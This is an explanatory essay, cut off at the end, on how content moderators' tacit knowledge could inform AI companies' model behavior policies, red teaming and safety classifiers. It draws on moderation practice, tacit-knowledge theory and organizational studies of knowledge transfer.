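# How content moderators' knowledge reaches AI model policies, red teaming and safety classifiers

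## Who moderates content, and which AI teams could use what they know

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts, pictures, videos, comments and sometimes whole accounts stay on an online service. It is one part of trust and safety, which is what technology companies call the work of keeping users safe, from writing the rules to enforcing them, and the departments that do it. Content moderators are a minority of the profession, as Shulruff and Menking point out in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (2026), a study based on interviews with 47 current and former trust and safety staff. Most people in these departments do other work, such as writing policy, building software, answering requests from the police or investigating criminal networks.

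Frontline moderators are paid workers who review individual items that users have reported or software has flagged, and decide each case. Many work for a vendor, an outside firm that supplies moderators under contract, rather than for the service whose rules they apply. By 2020, the major social media companies had outsourced the vast majority of their moderation to such firms (Paul Barrett, *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, 2020).

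Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude have since run into problems that moderators know well. They need rules about self-harm, fraud and child safety, an idea of how people will try to get around those rules, and software that catches those who try. A moderator who has spent years looking at disguised drug advertisements presumably knows things that would help. Whether that knowledge reaches the people doing this work at an AI company depends first on what records a moderator's job leaves.

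### One reported post

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) draws on two years of discussions between Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, and six services, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. It describes a simplified moderation sequence, since teams differ a good deal between companies, but the sequence is good enough to follow a single post through.

Training material from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the field's professional body, includes an invented post, a video of poppies set to soft instrumental music. The video is titled "My flower garden", and the account that uploaded it is named "Natural Opium 4 U".

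On upload, software compares the video with databases of known illegal material, finds no match and lets it through. A safety classifier may then check it. This is a model that sorts text, images or conversations by whether they break a rule, usually with a measure of its confidence. If the confidence is high enough, the service may remove an item with no human involved, which is common for spam. Otherwise the item waits for a moderator. Users can also report it, usually by choosing from a menu the rule they think it breaks. By 2023 classifiers were finding most of what the larger services took down. Ofcom cites YouTube's figure that automated flagging first detected 93.7% of the videos the service removed in the first quarter of that year.

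If a user reports the poppy video, the report joins a queue. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks items by how likely they are to break a rule, how fast people are sharing them and how serious the harm would be, so a quiet flower video could stay visible for some time before a moderator reviews it. The ranking affects what moderators can learn about abuse. They also typically see only items that a user or a classifier has already flagged, so their knowledge, however detailed, leaves out abuse that neither flagged.

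Eventually a moderator opens the video. The service's public rules may well prohibit drug sales, but they are unlikely to settle whether an account name counts as an offer to sell. The moderator checks the enforcement guideline, a detailed internal document on how to apply a public rule. According to TSPA's *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success*, a guideline should specify which parts of a post to consider (title, audio, caption, uploader's name), how much weight to give each, and which combinations violate the rule. It may also set the order for checking them. The other poppy videos on TSPA's list show why moderators need these instructions, since one has pornography at the 42-minute mark. Guidelines can also include lists of slurs and notes for particular countries or languages, such as whether Portuguese reviewers may treat a certain word as a joke. Companies often keep their guidelines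 private.

A content policy team writes the rules, an operations team turns them into guidelines and arranges the training, and engineers build the classifiers and the review screen. Where a vendor employs the moderators, the platform usually trains a few of the vendor's trainers, who then train everyone else. A moderator who finds that a guideline makes no sense for flower videos is therefore at least two steps away from anyone who could rewrite it. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* gives operations teams a key part in identifying where trouble is coming from, because they work closely with the moderators. It describes what the job should involve, but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

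The moderator now enters a decision, and the screen's design determines how much of the reasoning is recorded. On a "decision first" screen, the moderator picks an action, such as delete or no action. On an "information first" screen, the moderator marks what the item contains, and software works out the action. The second design can be more precise, but it is slower and costs more. Either way, the result is a label, the category a reviewer assigns to an item. Companies sometimes use labels to train classifiers, which is one reason TSPA gives for making them accurate and detailed. Neither screen, as TSPA describes it, has an obvious place for the moderator to explain why the account name looked suspicious.

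TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* describes two ways of checking moderators' decisions. A colleague or a dedicated quality team reviews a sample of past decisions, or managers put items with known answers into the ordinary queue to see how moderators handle them. A small collection of examples whose labels experts have agreed on is called a golden set, and it can be used to test models as well as people. When moderators keep getting something wrong, the cause may be poor training or a software fault, but it may equally be the rule. TSPA writes, "No policy can perfectly capture all real world scenarios." Until somebody investigates, a moderator who departs from a bad rule for a good reason scores the same as one who was careless, which makes it harder to learn from moderators.

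If the moderator deletes the video, its owner can usually appeal and have a reviewer look again. If the moderator cannot decide, or the guideline requires it, they escalate the case to a more senior or specialized team. In TSPA's example of a required escalation, a moderator who finds a nude photograph of a child must delete it and pass the case on for investigation. These specialists are often the platform's own employees, and they handle far fewer items than vendor staff, with much more information about each. TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* explains that a vendor's moderator might review a few reported messages without the access needed to go through a suspected offender's whole inbox. So one group tends to learn what abuse commonly looks like while another learns who is behind it, and the two may work for different firms.

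Much of this is now changing. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on vendors over the next few years as more advanced AI took over enforcement; Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied its moderators. By June AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios report relayed by Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The operations job is turning from managing vendors into managing AI systems, with people reviewing the edge cases, as Stamos (2026), in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety*, puts it to students at Stanford. (An edge case is an item that the existing rule does not clearly settle.)

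Accounts differ on how well the change is going. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees have complained of "skeleton teams" and of AI that misses nuance, especially outside English. It also reports Meta's reply that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Human judgment still has a role, but a different one. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing each system's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers before letting the system act. Those decisions become part of the standard for the system, so it is more important to know how the reviewers reached them.

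### Three places it could arrive

An AI company has to deal with harmful text that its own product might write, as well as what its users send, so its job differs from judging finished posts. A moderator's knowledge could be useful in three obvious places.

One is the model behavior policy, the company's rules for how its model should respond. It differs from the usage policy, which sets rules for the people using the model. A usage policy might forbid running scams, and a user who breaks it can lose the account. The behavior policy covers what the model should write when someone, who may have done nothing wrong, pastes in a suspicious message and asks how the trick works. OpenAI's behavior policy is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's usage policies, which are kept in a separate document, as a complement to the Spec that covers how people should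 use the company's products. The Spec pairs its principles with short worked examples, usually one good answer and one bad answer to a request close to a boundary. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should supply the plan, and an answer that starts by demanding an ethical justification counts as a violation.

Developers have to train a model to follow a written rule, and they commonly do this in two ways. They can show the model example conversations that follow the rule and adjust it so that similar answers become more likely. Or they can have people or another model rank possible answers, and use the rankings to produce a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. Anthropic uses its behavior policy for Claude, which it calls a constitution, for both kinds of training. It has Claude generate conversations to which the constitution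 is relevant, responses in line with it and rankings of alternative responses, and can train later models on all of these. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

The constitution mostly covers broad values, and Anthropic prefers explaining its reasons to listing rules. But Anthropic also gives Claude narrower guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity requests. These guidelines often contain detailed knowledge the model would otherwise lack, so a detail as specific as the habits of opium sellers seems more likely to appear in one of them than in the constitution. Even then, it might not reach the model. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully reflect its Model Spec, partly because training lags behind changes to the text and partly because no training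 covers every situation.

Moderators' knowledge could also help with red teaming, which is deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm so that the company can fix the problem. A tester picks a kind of misuse, writes requests that might produce it, records what the model does and reports any failures. Experience of how people misuse platforms matters most when the tester chooses what to try. For example, a tester who has never seen a drug listing that avoids the word "drug" will probably write requests that include it.

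Anthropic does something similar, which it calls policy vulnerability testing. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety identify concerns, which the company then tests by giving its models difficult prompts. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested when Claude might give out-of-date information. In response, Anthropic added a banner pointing users to authoritative sources, a fix outside the model. Other findings can lead to changes in training or in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins.

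Safety classifiers do much the same job at an AI company as on a platform, except that they can screen both what the user types and what the model writes back. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that run alongside the main conversation. Some have had extra training for the task, which traditionally relies on moderators' labels. Others work from written instructions. When those instructions are the policy itself, the method is called policy-as-prompt, and a better-worded exception could change the classifier's decisions without any new labeled examples. When a classifier detects a likely violation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, stop the answer in a narrow set of cases, or take action against the account. None of this changes what the underlying model has learned, so gaps in the classifier and gaps in the model's training have to be fixed separately.

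### Carriers, and what counts as a transfer

Moderators' knowledge can reach AI teams through labels, written guidelines and example cases. Labels are the most plentiful but probably preserve the least, since a label records the decision and very little of the reason for it. Written guidelines preserve more, including exceptions, but only those that somebody thought to write down. Example cases, such as golden sets and the paired answers in the Model Spec, show where a line falls but leave the reader or the model to work out why.

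Meetings let moderators and policy writers argue about content that the rules did not settle. Smaller platforms may hold a weekly "edge cases" meeting for this, according to TSPA's *Policy Models*, whereas platforms with thousands of reviewers rely on long written guidelines to keep everyone consistent. Knowledge also moves when a moderator takes a job at an AI company. The moderator brings everything they know, including what nobody managed to write down, but this is only one person's experience, and a nondisclosure agreement may limit how much of it they can share.

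In principle, all of these can move fairly freely within a single platform, but most can't move that freely between a platform and an AI company. Private guidelines and internal labels stay inside the platform unless someone shares or sells them, and an AI company's policy team isn't regularly invited to another firm's meetings.

Moderators' knowledge is best counted as transferred only if it changes a policy, what a tester tries or what a classifier catches. For example, a moderator may have learned that some sellers keep the video innocent and put the offer in the account name. That knowledge is transferred if a red team hears about it and starts hiding harmful requests in fields that nobody had thought to test, or if someone adds the pattern to a classifier's instructions and it begins to catch accounts it used to miss. Hiring the moderator is not enough, and neither is a consultation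 that changes no documents. A resemblance between a platform's rule and an AI company's rule is also weak evidence of a transfer, because a lawyer or an academic could have arrived at the same wording independently.

The test will miss some influence. For example, if a former moderator talks colleagues out of a bad rule before anyone drafts it, there may be no record of the conversation.

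## Theory: how much of a skilled judgement can be written down

Moderators might be able to put more of what they know into labels, guidelines and example cases if they had time and a willing listener. That depends on what kind of knowledge a skilled judgement is, which philosophers and sociologists have argued about since the 1940s, mostly using chess, bicycles and bread as examples. Much of the argument is about whether tacit knowledge, which is what a skilled person can do or recognize but has not put into words, can usually be put into words at all.

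### Knowing how, and knowing more than one can tell

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He imagines a good chess player who teaches a bad one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The bad player memorizes them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim applies to the position. Another rule about when to use the maxims won't help, because he would then have to see when to use that rule, and so on without end. Similarly, a new content reviewer can know the drug-sales guideline by heart and still not notice that "Natural Opium 4 U" is an offer.

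The argument shows that rules are never enough by themselves, but it leaves open whether any particular thing a good player knows can be written down. Ryle thought that people could extract principles from a practice they had mastered, as cookery writers do. He called such rules "banisters for toddlers", useful to people who are still learning. Skill comes from exercises, with examples to follow and someone to correct mistakes. He also thought that giving good advice takes abilities that doing the job well does not, so a company's most accurate moderator may not be the best person to brief its policy team.

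Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), argues that skilled people struggle to explain what they do because of how they use their attention. A batsman watches the ball and relies on the feel of the bat. Polanyi calls his knowledge of the ball focal and his knowledge of the bat subsidiary, and argues that nobody can know the same thing in both ways at once, so a batsman who starts studying the bat misses the ball.

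He thought recognition worked in the same way. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, but any description they give would fit many others. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among several. Medical students read lists of symptoms but learn to recognize a disease by seeing patients. Spotting a fake account is presumably a similar skill.

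Examples help, but the learner still has to work out what matters about each one, and a learner who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say. Asking experts for their reasons can also mislead. Polanyi cites an experiment in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. A moderator could likewise judge an account correctly but sincerely misidentify what gave it away.

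In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies without being able to explain how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. Collins's standard example is the rules of a language.

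In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realize what the listener needs to hear. He believes that people could in principle spell out somatic knowledge too, and that only collective knowledge can't be put into words, as far as anyone can foresee. His early research was on scientists learning to build a new type of laser. They had to spend time with people who knew how, which made the knowledge look mysterious, but a lot of it was merely relational. All three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. So a moderator's saying "you just have to see a few hundred of these" is poor evidence that nobody could write the knowledge down.

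*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) disputes Collins's treatment of somatic knowledge, arguing that the obstacle to writing it down is its structure, not the number of conditions to record. If the number were the obstacle, better recording tools and more computing power would eventually overcome it.

### The bread machine

Managers mostly know the idea of tacit knowledge from Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi's book *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), which treats it as something a firm can convert. *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation* (Nonaka 1994) had already set out the four steps. In socialization, one person learns a skill from another by watching and copying, as when a new moderator sits beside an experienced one. In externalization, people put the skill into words, often starting from a metaphor. In combination,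 they join the result to other written knowledge, so a policy team might merge moderators' notes with legal advice in a single guideline. In internalization, people practise what they have read until it becomes a skill again. The cycle then repeats with more people, and Nonaka thought it could sometimes extend from one organization to another, as an AI company would need it to.

Nonaka and Takeuchi's example is a home bread-making machine that the Japanese company Matsushita introduced in 1987. An early prototype made disappointing bread. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel, who couldn't explain how he kneaded. After repeated failures she learned to knead as he did, and she described the movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch". The engineers also went to the hotel to knead dough. After a year of trial and error,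 they fitted the inside of the case with ribs that held the dough back while the propeller turned, and the machine made good bread.

Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, argues that Nonaka and Takeuchi misread Polanyi by treating tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has articulated yet. For Polanyi, what a baker relies on while kneading has meaning only as part of the kneading, and a baker who stops to examine it is doing something else. On this account, Tanaka put only the technical part of the skill into words, and the rest showed only in the bread she made.

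Tsoukas still sees value in talking about skills, because remarks such as "look at this" or "compare this to that" can lead others to notice what they had been missing. "Twisting stretch" seems to have worked this way, and it must have helped that the engineers had handled dough. A phrase that moderators use among themselves might be much less useful to a policy writer who has never worked through a queue.

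Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the conversion claim by making bread with and without a machine and analysing the actions involved. They found that the machine mimics only a few of the baker's actions and that the rest of its success depends on what other people bring to the job. Similarly, a safety classifier could appear to capture more of moderators' knowledge than it does if appeals staff and specialist teams are handling the cases it gets wrong.

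In their reply, *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, Nonaka and von Krogh (2009) place tacit and explicit knowledge on a continuum and maintain that some knowledge moves along it. They report a survey of 105 managers in Japanese firms in which all four steps helped to explain knowledge creation. Metaphor and dialogue, which Nonaka had expected to be important for putting knowledge into words, turned out not to be. They also concede that language cannot represent knowledge at the bodily extreme of the continuum. Both sides therefore accept that people can put some of what an expert knows into words, but not all of it. For a company writing a guideline, how much can be put into words matters more than whether to call the process conversion.

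Relational knowledge is tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships, as Lynch summarizes Collins's view in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*. Moderators could have a lot of it, since those who work for a vendor are so far from the rule writers that much will go unsaid because nobody asks. A sellers' trick that the whole night shift discusses openly may still be tacit to the policy team. Vendors and moderators may also have reasons not to share what they know, since a vendor sells its reviewers' expertise and a moderator who explains the job thoroughly could be helping to automate it.

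Experts can also fail to say things that turn out to be sayable. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, worked with conversations in which young children made mistakes in arithmetic. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. A language model, GPT-4o, read examples and wrote out the steps the experts seemed to be following. The researchers gave these steps to about 90 novices, and gave a similar number a three-step method that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing experts. The novices with the model's steps came closer to the experts' scores. (A model also did the scoring, which the researchers compared with ratings by experienced tutors.)

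Cho and colleagues take the result as support for Polanyi, because the experts knew more than they told. It also counts against stronger readings of Polanyi, since the missing knowledge could be put into words once a model was used to find it in what the experts did. Moderators would be harder to study this way because a decision such as "delete" shows almost none of the skill behind it, while a tutor's choice of words shows much more. People may also change what they post to avoid being caught by moderators, which children don't do with the mistakes a tutor corrects.

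### An invented case: the umbrella

In an invented case, a fifteen-year-old posts a photograph of his new trainers, and a stranger comments, "Don't forget your umbrella on Saturday." Somebody reports the comment as a threat. Three weeks earlier, in the same town, a group of teenagers beat up a boy at a bus stop in heavy rain and shared a video of it. Telling someone to bring an umbrella now means that they will be beaten next.

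The guideline defines a threat as a stated intention to injure an identifiable person, and lists coded phrases that also count. Umbrellas are not on the list, so a moderator who followed the guideline exactly would leave the comment up, but this moderator escalates it.

| Part of the judgement | In this case | Kind of knowledge | What could pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule says | A stated intention to injure, or a phrase on the list | Already explicit | The guideline |
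| What the moderator remembers | Removing the bus stop video, then two more umbrella comments last week | Relational | A new line in the guideline |
| What they recognize at sight | The comment looks wrong before they can say why | Partly relational, partly somatic | Paired examples, with correction |
| What they know of the community | The beaten boy's friends make umbrella jokes too, and he doesn't mind | Collective | Continued contact |
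| What they sense about a trend | People are dropping the word and posting a rain cloud | Mostly collective | Continued contact, with dated notes |

The memory is the easiest to pass on because it fits in one rule: in this town, escalate comments that mention an umbrella together with a day or a place. That rule would also catch a mother reminding her son about the weather. Adding an exception for mothers would not solve Ryle's problem, because in the next case a reviewer would still have to recognise which comments the rule is meant for.

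Recognition at sight is harder to classify. Suppose the moderator was reacting to an account with no connection to the boy, and to a full stop where teenagers in this town would normally leave one out. Anyone who notices those features can write them down, so that part of the knowledge is relational. The rest is closest to somatic knowledge, though the fit is loose because it isn't a physical skill like balancing. It would probably be best taught with pairs of examples, in which a friend and a stranger use the same words, and with someone to correct the learner's guesses.

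Moderators can't correct their mistakes as easily as a cyclist who falls off, because they rarely find out whether anything happened after they escalated a post. Quality checks wouldn't necessarily help, since they could count the escalation as an error. Moderators also often disagree with one another, so some of what feels like recognition may be habit or prejudice. Theorists of tacit knowledge mostly write about bakers, doctors and chess players, whose skill nobody doubts, so their work is a poor guide to telling skill from confidence.

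A guideline could require reviewers to check whether the commenter is a friend, but people learn to distinguish friendly from hostile mockery among these particular teenagers by being around them. The moderator may know little about this community, especially if they work for a vendor in another country and see the town only through its reported posts. The person who reported the comment probably knows far more, but the report menu let them contribute only one word, "threat".

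A moderator's sense of a trend comes partly from counting, which software could do if anyone thought to ask for it. The rest is a feel for how this group's jokes tend to develop, and it could be wrong. By next month, people across the country might be using the phrase as a harmless joke, and the new line in the guideline would be sending those jokes to a specialist team.

### What a language model changes

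Ryle and Polanyi wrote long before anyone could train a model on a large share of the world's text. Such a model has processed many quarrels, jokes and threats, and it may well pick up things that no guideline mentions, such as that a stranger's kind remark can be menacing if it names a day. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, meaning rules that a system represents only implicitly but that affect what it does. This is less demanding than collective knowledge, which Collins ties to taking part in a society. But if a model judges veiled threats correctly, a company has little reason to care which definition it meets.

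In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins now accepts that language models could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet, but he still doubts they can learn what never appears there. Collins and Thorne (2026) give an example in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. It looked professional and a physics professor had written it, but the physicists ignored it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and they recognized an outdated anti-relativity argument. They had learned to make such judgements largely by talking to one another, in a closed group whose conversations models cannot read. Moderators' knowledge of a new code probably begins the same way, as a remark between desks or in a team chat.

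Collins and Thorne also describe "overshadowing", in which a model gives the usual answer to a slightly altered question because the usual version dominates what has been written. A model could easily make this mistake with the umbrella comment, because there are so many ordinary sentences about umbrellas. Collins and Thorne admit that their examples of failure may not last. ChatGPT got an altered version of a famous probability puzzle wrong in 2023, and later models got it right. They attribute this to changes in what people had written or to fixes by hand, not to better reasoning. Models have improved so much since then that this looks doubtful as a general explanation. The point about access holds either way, because a model can't infer what umbrellas mean in the town without recent posts from there, however well it reasons. *More problems of large language models* (2026), which sorts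 model failures into 13 kinds, also gives sources of information as the one main cause.

A platform could supply much of the missing context by showing a model the boy's recent comments, the removal of the bus stop video and last week's decisions. The model might then do as well as a moderator who knows the town only from the same material. An AI company usually has less to work with. When a worried parent pastes the comment into a chatbot, it gets one sentence and whatever the parent thinks to add, though it can ask for more.

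### Predictions, and what needs observing

If the theory is right, written guidelines should help new reviewers most, and each extra page should help less than the one before. Interviews with moderators should recover a lot of relational knowledge with little effort, but interviewers should check moderators' stated reasons against their past decisions. If a moderator leaves for an AI company, their knowledge of local codes should go out of date first. They wouldn't know about the rain cloud, but they would probably still think to ask whether an innocent phrase meant something else locally, and a red team could use that habit for years.

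No theory establishes how much of moderators' knowledge is merely unsaid and how much is collective. An AI company could record much of it with interviews and a good editor if most is merely unsaid, but would need people who stay in touch with the communities concerned if most is collective. Theory also can't establish whether anyone asks moderators, or whether a team at another firm can use their answers, a difficulty that Gabriel Szulanski and Paul Carlile studied inside companies. A trial could settle part of this. Researchers could give one group of reviewers a guideline that moderators had helped to write, a second group the same guideline with corrected examples, and a third group the guideline, the examples and regular calls with working moderators. They would compare the groups' decisions on new cases at the start and again after the slang had changed.

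## Workplace studies: what happens to knowledge when one team hands work to another

Companies had trouble moving know-how between departments long before any built AI models. Researchers have studied the problem in large corporations, photocopier repair, a natural history museum and hospitals. None of this research involves moderators, so it is evidence by analogy, and some analogies are much closer than others.

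### Why good practices stay where they are

When divisions fail to learn from one another, managers usually blame attitudes, such as jealousy or a dislike of anything "not invented here". Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, tested this explanation at eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. He studied 122 attempts by one unit to copy something that another unit did better. For each attempt, he sent questionnaires to the source, the recipient and a third party, and 271 (61%) were returned.

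Some questions covered how difficult the transfer had been, including delays, overspending and problems at each stage. Others measured nine possible barriers. Szulanski then used canonical correlation, which weights the measures so that the weighted total of the difficulties tracks the weighted total of the barriers as closely as possible. The two totals had a correlation of 0.87. Barriers with larger weights contributed more to their total. The examples in the last column are invented.

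| Barrier | Weight | How it might look between moderators and an AI team |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.54 | The policy team has never enforced a rule and doesn't know what to ask |
| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 | Moderators spot fake accounts reliably, but nobody can say how |
| Arduous relationship | 0.33 | Every question goes through a vendor's account manager |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 | Engineers would rather invent their own abuse categories |
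| Barren organizational context | 0.10 | Nobody can justify the cost of visiting a moderation site |
| Source seems unreliable | 0.09 | The AI team doubts that contractors understand the subject |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 | No figures show that the moderators' method works |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 | Moderators fear they are helping to automate their own jobs |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | −0.25 | Nobody has the job of keeping the guidance up to date |

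Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognize useful knowledge and apply it, and it depends mostly on what the recipient already knows. Causal ambiguity means that people cannot work out exactly why a practice succeeds or fails. Both mattered more than anyone's motivation. (The negative weight at the bottom surprised Szulanski, who suggests that units with strong routines first had to unlearn their old ones.)

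If the same holds for moderation, moderators could fail to pass their knowledge to an AI company even when both sides are willing. Hiring one person who has worked in both moderation and policy might help a lot, while paying moderators more for their time would do little if the policy team can't tell a revealing answer from a routine one. Causal ambiguity could be worse than in Szulanski's companies, since moderators rarely find out whether a decision was right.

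The ranking is less secure than it looks in the table. The main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires because of unanswered questions. A second analysis, with 142, kept the same three barriers at the top, but the smaller weights changed. Some of the questions also overlap. One item about barriers was about whether the recipient had the necessary skills, and one about difficulties was about whether the recipient knew what to ask the source. Someone who thought the recipient incompetent would probably answer both the same way, which would raise the correlation. Szulanski also acknowledges that abandoned transfers were hard to find, so the worst failures are mostly missing.

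Of his results, the low weights for motivation should apply least to AI companies. He recruited firms that were eager to spread good practices and already trying to, and each transfer stayed within one firm, where, as he points out, confidentiality and legal obstacles are smaller. A vendor that sells its reviewers' expertise has much more reason to withhold knowledge from a client than one Chevron refinery has to withhold it from another.

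Brown and Duguid (2001) argue in *Knowledge and Organization* that knowledge moves easily among people who do the same kind of work, whoever employs them. They use this to explain why researchers describe knowledge as "sticky" inside firms yet "leaky" between them. A moderator might therefore explain a new scam more easily to a trust and safety specialist at an AI company than to an engineer at the platform. The specialist would still have to explain it to the AI company's engineers.

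Szulanski divides a transfer into stages, including ramp-up, which begins on the first day the recipient uses the new practice. Unexpected problems appear then, and the recipient has a fairly short time to fix them. An AI company that consults moderators while drafting a classifier's instructions, but ends their contract at launch, would lose their help just as it began applying the instructions to real users.

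### What interviews and manuals leave out

AI developers have tried to collect experts' knowledge before. Expert systems, which many companies bought in the 1980s, were programs that reasoned from rules. "Knowledge engineers" wrote these rules after interviewing specialists such as doctors, and added them gradually because nobody could define everything the program needed in advance.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years doing fieldwork in laboratories that built expert systems. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she describes engineers who relied heavily on interviews, often with a single expert, and seldom watched anyone at work. They thought of knowledge as facts and rules in the expert's head, so they left out what people know from working alongside others, such as whom to ask or which official procedure everyone ignores.

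An AI company could easily make the same mistake by interviewing one senior trust and safety manager and writing up the answers. The manager would probably describe how the guideline should work. Someone who watched moderators for a week might see that they check the account name before they open the video, a habit the manager may not know about.

In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a paper for an MIT course, Roy disputes Forsythe's diagnosis. Roy puts more blame on the restrictive formats in which engineers had to record knowledge than on their idea of what knowledge is. Any such format builds in assumptions about what exists and how to reason about it, so even a good interviewer would have had to leave out much of what the expert said.

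The disagreement matters more now that a classifier can work from instructions in ordinary prose. If Roy is right, policy-as-prompt should remove much of the problem, because a moderator's hedged, untidy explanation can go straight into the instructions. Forsythe's account suggests the explanation will still be missing, because nobody will have asked for it or watched the work. They could both be partly right. Forsythe's evidence comes from close observation of a few laboratories and doesn't measure how much worse the missing knowledge made the systems. The engineers she studied also regarded the people they interviewed as experts, and an AI team may not see a vendor's moderators that way.

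Research on photocopier repair suggests that the knowledge missing from written instructions may be in the stories workers tell each other. By 1984, Julian Orr of Xerox's research center in California was studying the company's repair technicians, and his book, *Talking about Machines*, came out in 1996. Xerox's manuals led technicians through a diagnosis step by step, but could only cover faults that their writers had foreseen. According to an account of Orr's research in Works in Progress, technicians solved the most baffling faults by discussing them. They learned most from "war stories", in which one technician told others how they had worked through a puzzling problem.

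A war story includes the misleading symptom, the repairs that didn't help and the clue that did, and it can also include the customer. Geiger (2008), in a review of Orr's book titled *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, stresses Orr's conclusion that technicians maintain a three-way relationship between themselves, their customers and the machines. A copier that satisfies one office may draw constant complaints in another, so technicians have to know which kind of office they are dealing with.

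Moderators' most useful knowledge may well circulate in the same way, in team chats and conversations between shifts. An AI team that reads only the guideline would miss it. The team would probably learn more by asking a moderator "What was the last case that fooled you?" than by asking for the rule, because the answer would include the mistakes. The label on the poppy video records only that the moderator deleted it, but the moderator might also explain that three colleagues had approved similar videos before one of them noticed the account names.

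However, understanding a story depends heavily on what the listener already knows. Technicians could follow each other's stories because they all knew the machines, and Orr's technical background must have helped him understand what he heard. A model trainer without a moderator's background might mistake the poppy story for a warning about flowers. Bad stories are also easier to identify in repair work, because the copier either starts working or it doesn't, whereas a moderator's mistaken theory about scammers could circulate for months.

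### Different words, different meanings, different interests

Even when the right people are talking, they may fail to understand one another for different reasons. In *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming*, Carlile (2004) distinguishes three kinds of boundary between groups of specialists. At a syntactic boundary, the groups need a common vocabulary. At a semantic boundary, they may share the words, but something new has changed what the words mean, so each group has to learn how the other understands them. At a pragmatic boundary, their interests also conflict, and using one group's knowledge would create problems for another, so they have to negotiate and some of them have to change how they work.

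Moderators and AI teams could meet all three. Moderators talk about "actioning" a post and model trainers about "refusals", a difference that a glossary would quickly resolve. "Self-harm content" is harder. A moderator decides whether to remove, restrict or leave up a post, but a person who tells a chatbot about harming themselves needs a reply, and deleting their message would be a terrible response. A platform's definition is therefore not much use for a model behavior policy until someone works out how the model should respond.

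A conflict of interests arises when a moderator points out that a planned classifier will block questions from abuse survivors, and fixing it would delay the product. Everyone in the meeting may understand the point. According to Carlile, serious trouble comes when people treat a conflict like this as just passing on information. In this example, the AI team thanks the moderator, files the notes and releases the classifier unchanged.

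Carlile gives a commercial example in *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (2004). In the early 1990s General Electric began selling passenger jet engines at cost and earning its money from servicing them. The engines had to be easy to service, so GE arranged for maintenance staff to meet the design engineers and, in some cases, to press for design changes. GE went from a distant third in the market to first within a decade. Its rival Pratt & Whitney bought service companies too, but did not redesign its engines or reorganize around them. It could make money servicing GE's engines but usually lost money servicing its own.

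An AI company could likewise hire moderators who know where its product goes wrong and leave its design process unchanged. GE's maintenance workers had influence partly because the firm's profits depended on what they knew. A former moderator at an AI company may have no such leverage, particularly if a badly worded safety rule mainly harms users. However, Carlile uses the engine market to illustrate his framework, and many other things could have helped GE. His main research was on product development, including *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002), an ethnography of four departments that depended on one another to make a single product. A vendor's moderators and an AI company's trainers may not share an employer who can order them to settle a dispute, as departments of one company do.

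### Documents that each side reads differently

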